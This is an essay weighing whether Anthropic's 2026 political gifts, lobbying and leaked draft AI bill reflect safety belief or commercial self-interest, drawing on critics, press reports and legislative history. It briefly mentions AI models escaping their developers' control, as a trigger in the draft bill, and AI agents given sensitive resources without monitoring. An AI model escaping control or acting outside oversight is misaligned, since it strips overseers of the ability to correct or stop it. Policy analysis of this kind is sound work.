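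Anthropic was also already doing much of what it asked for in February. It publishes risk reports, including one from August 2026 that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). A company can gain from a rule that requires its competitors to do what it already does.

But OpenAI would not have had to change much either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment and gave failing grades for safety to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which would probably have had to change the most. But companies with the worst safety practices have to change the most under any safety rule, so this pattern is weak evidence about Anthropic's motive.

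Outside evaluation is a bigger risk for Anthropic than publishing its own reports. Mowshowitz discusses several problems, including an instance in which AI agents had access to sensitive resources without restrictions or monitoring. Independent evaluators might find other problems that the company had missed or would rather not publish.

Export controls fit the self-interest explanation best. Limits on chip sales to China slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors and cost Anthropic little, because it sells AI models, not chips. They may also leave more chips for American buyers. In July, Anthropic also asked for curbs on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a competitor's model. Such curbs would directly protect its main product. Anthropic said it wanted to keep democracies' best technology from strengthening authoritarian states. People with no stake in the company share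 this concern, but Anthropic would have reason to ask for these measures even if it cared only about competition.

### Critics who distrust any AI company's money

Some critics on the left consider the quality of the rules irrelevant. In March, Andrabi wrote in The Nation that each AI company wanted people to believe it was one of "the good ones", but that all of them were protecting their profits. He wanted a national moratorium on new data centres and, eventually, public ownership of the AI industry.

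Andrabi called Jobs and Democracy "Anthropic's super PAC" a month before the restriction on the company's gift became public. If the restriction held, the company itself did not pay for the ads he criticised, although money from its executives and staff later helped fund the super PAC. His broader objection also applies to lobbying and public education. A company that spends $40 million on the debate over its own regulation has a kind of influence that most voters lack.

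Craig Holman of Public Citizen raised a narrower, legal concern that a contractor's money could reach super PACs through a nonprofit. In *Big Tech’s Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, published by In These Times, Maegan Llerena and Theo Oshiro of the campaign group Make the Road Action objected to technology companies' political spending in general, without naming Anthropic. They wanted Congress to tax AI companies and guarantee jobs for workers who fear losing theirs to automation.

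Anthropic asked for neither measure in its two posts about the gifts. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, similarly complains that the company concentrates on future catastrophes and neglects harms AI already causes, such as chatbot errors. Rules about rare disasters probably cost a developer less from day to day than a tax or liability for ordinary mistakes would. But someone whose main fear was an engineered pandemic would also put biological weapons first, so these omissions are only weak evidence of self-interest.

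Matt Sledge suggested another motive in The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). He said the AI networks might be trying to "buy themselves a few friends in Congress", since a few members who can stop a bill may be as useful as members who can pass one. This motive fits Leading the Future better than Anthropic. A few friendly members could help Anthropic stop a preemption bill, but it would need a majority to enact the testing and penalties it wanted.

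### Reputation and belief

Futurism described the February gift as part of Anthropic's "war with bitter rival OpenAI". Even if Congress never passed a law, a public fight over regulation could attract customers and staff to Anthropic by making it look more responsible than OpenAI.

Anthropic promotes that reputation. On the day its shares began trading in November, its president, Daniela Amodei, told an audience at the Nasdaq exchange that its "safety-first" culture set it apart, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). The share sale raised more than $81 billion, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). That is about 2,000 times as much as the company gave Public First Action. If the gifts had made investors willing to pay even 0.05% more, Anthropic would have recovered the money. There is no evidence that the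 gifts had this effect, but because such a small increase would have covered them, their size is a poor measure of sacrifice.

Another explanation is that Anthropic's leaders were acting on their beliefs about AI. Nolan reports that most of the company's early employees came from the AI safety community and many from effective altruism, whose followers came to see AI as one of humanity's most neglected risks. People with those beliefs might have made the gift even if they expected it to cost the company money. A critic could still object that a small movement with access to a very rich company has too much influence over the law.

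Belief may also matter less in the company's decisions than it once did. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises the arguments of a critic who thought that fundraising and competition drove those decisions more than formal safety rules did.

### The Center for AI Safety's statement

The most prominent attack from people worried about AI came on 18 November 2026, the day before the share sale. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories declared that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". They wrote that it used "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". The statement did not mention the gifts to Public First Action.

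Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists the organisers' three main charges:

- Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems, but presents it to investors as one of its main advantages.
- In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) called them a "rare coalition". Some of them want opposite things from the law. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, while Guillaume Verdon founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Other signatories included Tim Estes, who chairs Alliance for a Better Future, the pro-AI group that backed three Republican Senate candidates, and Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors.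 The signatories would not agree on what good regulation looks like, so the number of signatures cannot show which regulation was self-serving.

The charge about pausing is the most relevant to the gift, because Anthropic dropped its commitments in the same month that it first gave money to Public First Action. It may have wanted credit for supporting regulation without having to restrain itself, or it may have concluded that restraint by one company achieves little. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* describes a vicious cycle in which companies loosen their commitments to avoid falling behind, development speeds up, and the pressure to loosen them further grows. A law that binds every developer could break that cycle. A company that believed this would have a sincere reason to campaign for the law and a commercial reason not to slow down until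 it passed.

Other critics focus on how Anthropic behaves as a developer. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September, said Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating each other than about safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company was trying to start a "race to the top", in which developers compete on safety.

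These criticisms may be right even if the gift was sincere. People who take large risks can still want a law that limits everyone. Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". If that describes Anthropic, its executives sincerely believe that what helps the company helps the world, so their sincerity would not show whether the policy is good.

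### The bill Anthropic wrote

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft is better evidence of the company's priorities than its posts are, because Anthropic had to choose exact legal wording and did not expect the public to read it.

The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

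| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|
| Who could block a model | A federal court, if the Commerce Department proved its case | The Commerce Secretary, after which the developer could demand a hearing |
| Outside evaluators | Would register with the government and certify themselves | Licensed, for the largest developers |
| State powers | Overrides frontier laws, and bars states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Similar override, without the bar on suspending models |

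In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) wrote that Anthropic's draft bill read like "business interests winning out over its purported safety concerns". Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI pointed out that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that a court deciding whether to block a model would have to weigh the harm that blocking it might do to the developer and its users, but not the harm of leaving it available. But Hashim found the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

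The critics included Alex Bores, whom the Public First network had spent about $13 million supporting. His criticism is some evidence that the network's help did not buy loyalty to Anthropic, although he had already lost his primary.

*Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company as on the defensive. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied within three days of the leak that the draft was a partial translation of the company's published framework into legal language. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his reply at length. Cimino said that the casualty threshold came from California law, that the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse, and that Anthropic would revise the section on preemption. Amodei later admitted this section was too broad and wrote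 that he had never read the draft.

Amodei also defended the role of the courts. He argued that an agency free to block any model may grow careless and approve too much, and that having to justify its decisions to a judge would make it rigorous. This argument is plausible for routine decisions but weaker in an emergency, when the government may have only days to act and would depend on evidence from an evaluator the developer had chosen. Mowshowitz thinks regulators should be able to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterwards, because some harms would be permanent.

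Anthropic had an unusual reason to fear a powerful regulator. The Pentagon had already labelled it a supply chain risk, and Mowshowitz notes that the government had effectively blocked one of its models, Fable 5, without a formal procedure. A company with that experience might want a judge involved even if it sincerely supported safety rules. Its motive would still be partly self-protection, and court involvement would make the public less safe if the court acted too slowly.

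The draft is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's February condition that Congress enact stronger safeguards before overriding state laws. It went further than the laws in California and New York by requiring outside evaluation and giving the federal government some power to block a model. But it would also have taken powers away from states without letting the Commerce Department tighten the standards later.

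### Anthropic's record on earlier bills

The Center for AI Safety's charge that Anthropic weakened bills is partly a dispute about tactics. Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047, and Amodei says he wrote most of the letter proposing them. By his account, the governor was almost certain to veto the original bill unless at least one large AI company supported it or stayed neutral, and all of them hated it. Anthropic tried and failed to find a version they would tolerate. It then cautiously supported the amended bill, even though an investor had threatened the company to get it to oppose the bill outright.

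The governor vetoed SB 1047 anyway. That supports Amodei's view that the original could not have become law, but it also means the concessions achieved nothing that year.

Critics have also called SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in 2025, too weak. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for the law's whistleblower protections. Amodei says Anthropic had earlier drafted something stronger, and that the bill's authors compromised to win the neutrality of at least one other large developer. He adds that the law made it possible for Anthropic to promote stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and that the company played a key part in passing a stronger law in Illinois.

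If this account is accurate, it is good evidence against the idea that Anthropic wanted only weak rules it already followed. But Amodei is describing his own company's work, and he says much of it took place in private. Drafts and letters from legislators' offices would show whether Anthropic's changes usually made bills stricter or looser.

### Where Anthropic had something to lose

Either a fear of catastrophe or a wish to look responsible could have led Anthropic to publish risk reports, endorse transparency laws and give $40 million. Its actions when its principles and profits seemed to conflict are more useful evidence.

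The strongest example of the donation working against Anthropic's interest is the company's dispute with the Trump administration. By February 2026, Anthropic knew that its support for state laws angered the White House, and it held a large Pentagon contract. It could legally have given to Public First Action in secret, but it announced the gift. Amodei now says some officials were hostile to the company partly because it was willing to fight for regulation.

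The evidence has limits. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was largely about how the military could use Claude, so Anthropic did not lose the contract simply because it supported regulation. Announcing the gift also brought favourable publicity. Anthropic tried to limit the damage by assuring the administration in October 2025 that its AI was not "woke", as 404 Media reported. Still, a company that wanted only to protect its government business could have stayed quiet about state laws.

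The behaviour of other large developers is also evidence against the capture theory. If strict rules mainly protected the biggest companies, those companies should have welcomed them. But Axios reported in February that Anthropic's peers were backing groups opposed to a patchwork of state rules. OpenAI supported several state laws by June 2026, but only after opposing them had become more politically damaging. Anthropic might have expected an advantage over other large developers, though OpenAI's lead in risk assessment makes that less likely.

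However, the leaked draft weakens the evidence from Anthropic's July post. A general call for the power to block dangerous models appears to go against a developer's interest, but the company's own draft made that power difficult to use. Amodei has also been plainer than the company about the money's political purpose. Anthropic says both gifts were for public education and policy work, while Amodei wrote that in 2025 and 2026 it had funded a counterweight to Leading the Future. He may have been including his own gift to a super PAC, though, and education can also serve as a counterweight.

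According to 凤凰网科技, Amodei said Anthropic would support mandatory audits, evaluators with the same access as employees, waiting periods to slow recursive self-improvement, and a federal law that mainly sets a minimum for the states. Outsiders can check that promise against Anthropic's position on the SAFE AI Act, which contains several similar measures, including evaluators inside the companies and limits on how fast models gain capabilities. Those limits would restrict the work that critics say Anthropic is racing to finish first. If Anthropic endorses the limits and opposes amendments that would weaken them, it will be harder to argue that the company supports only regulation that suits its business.
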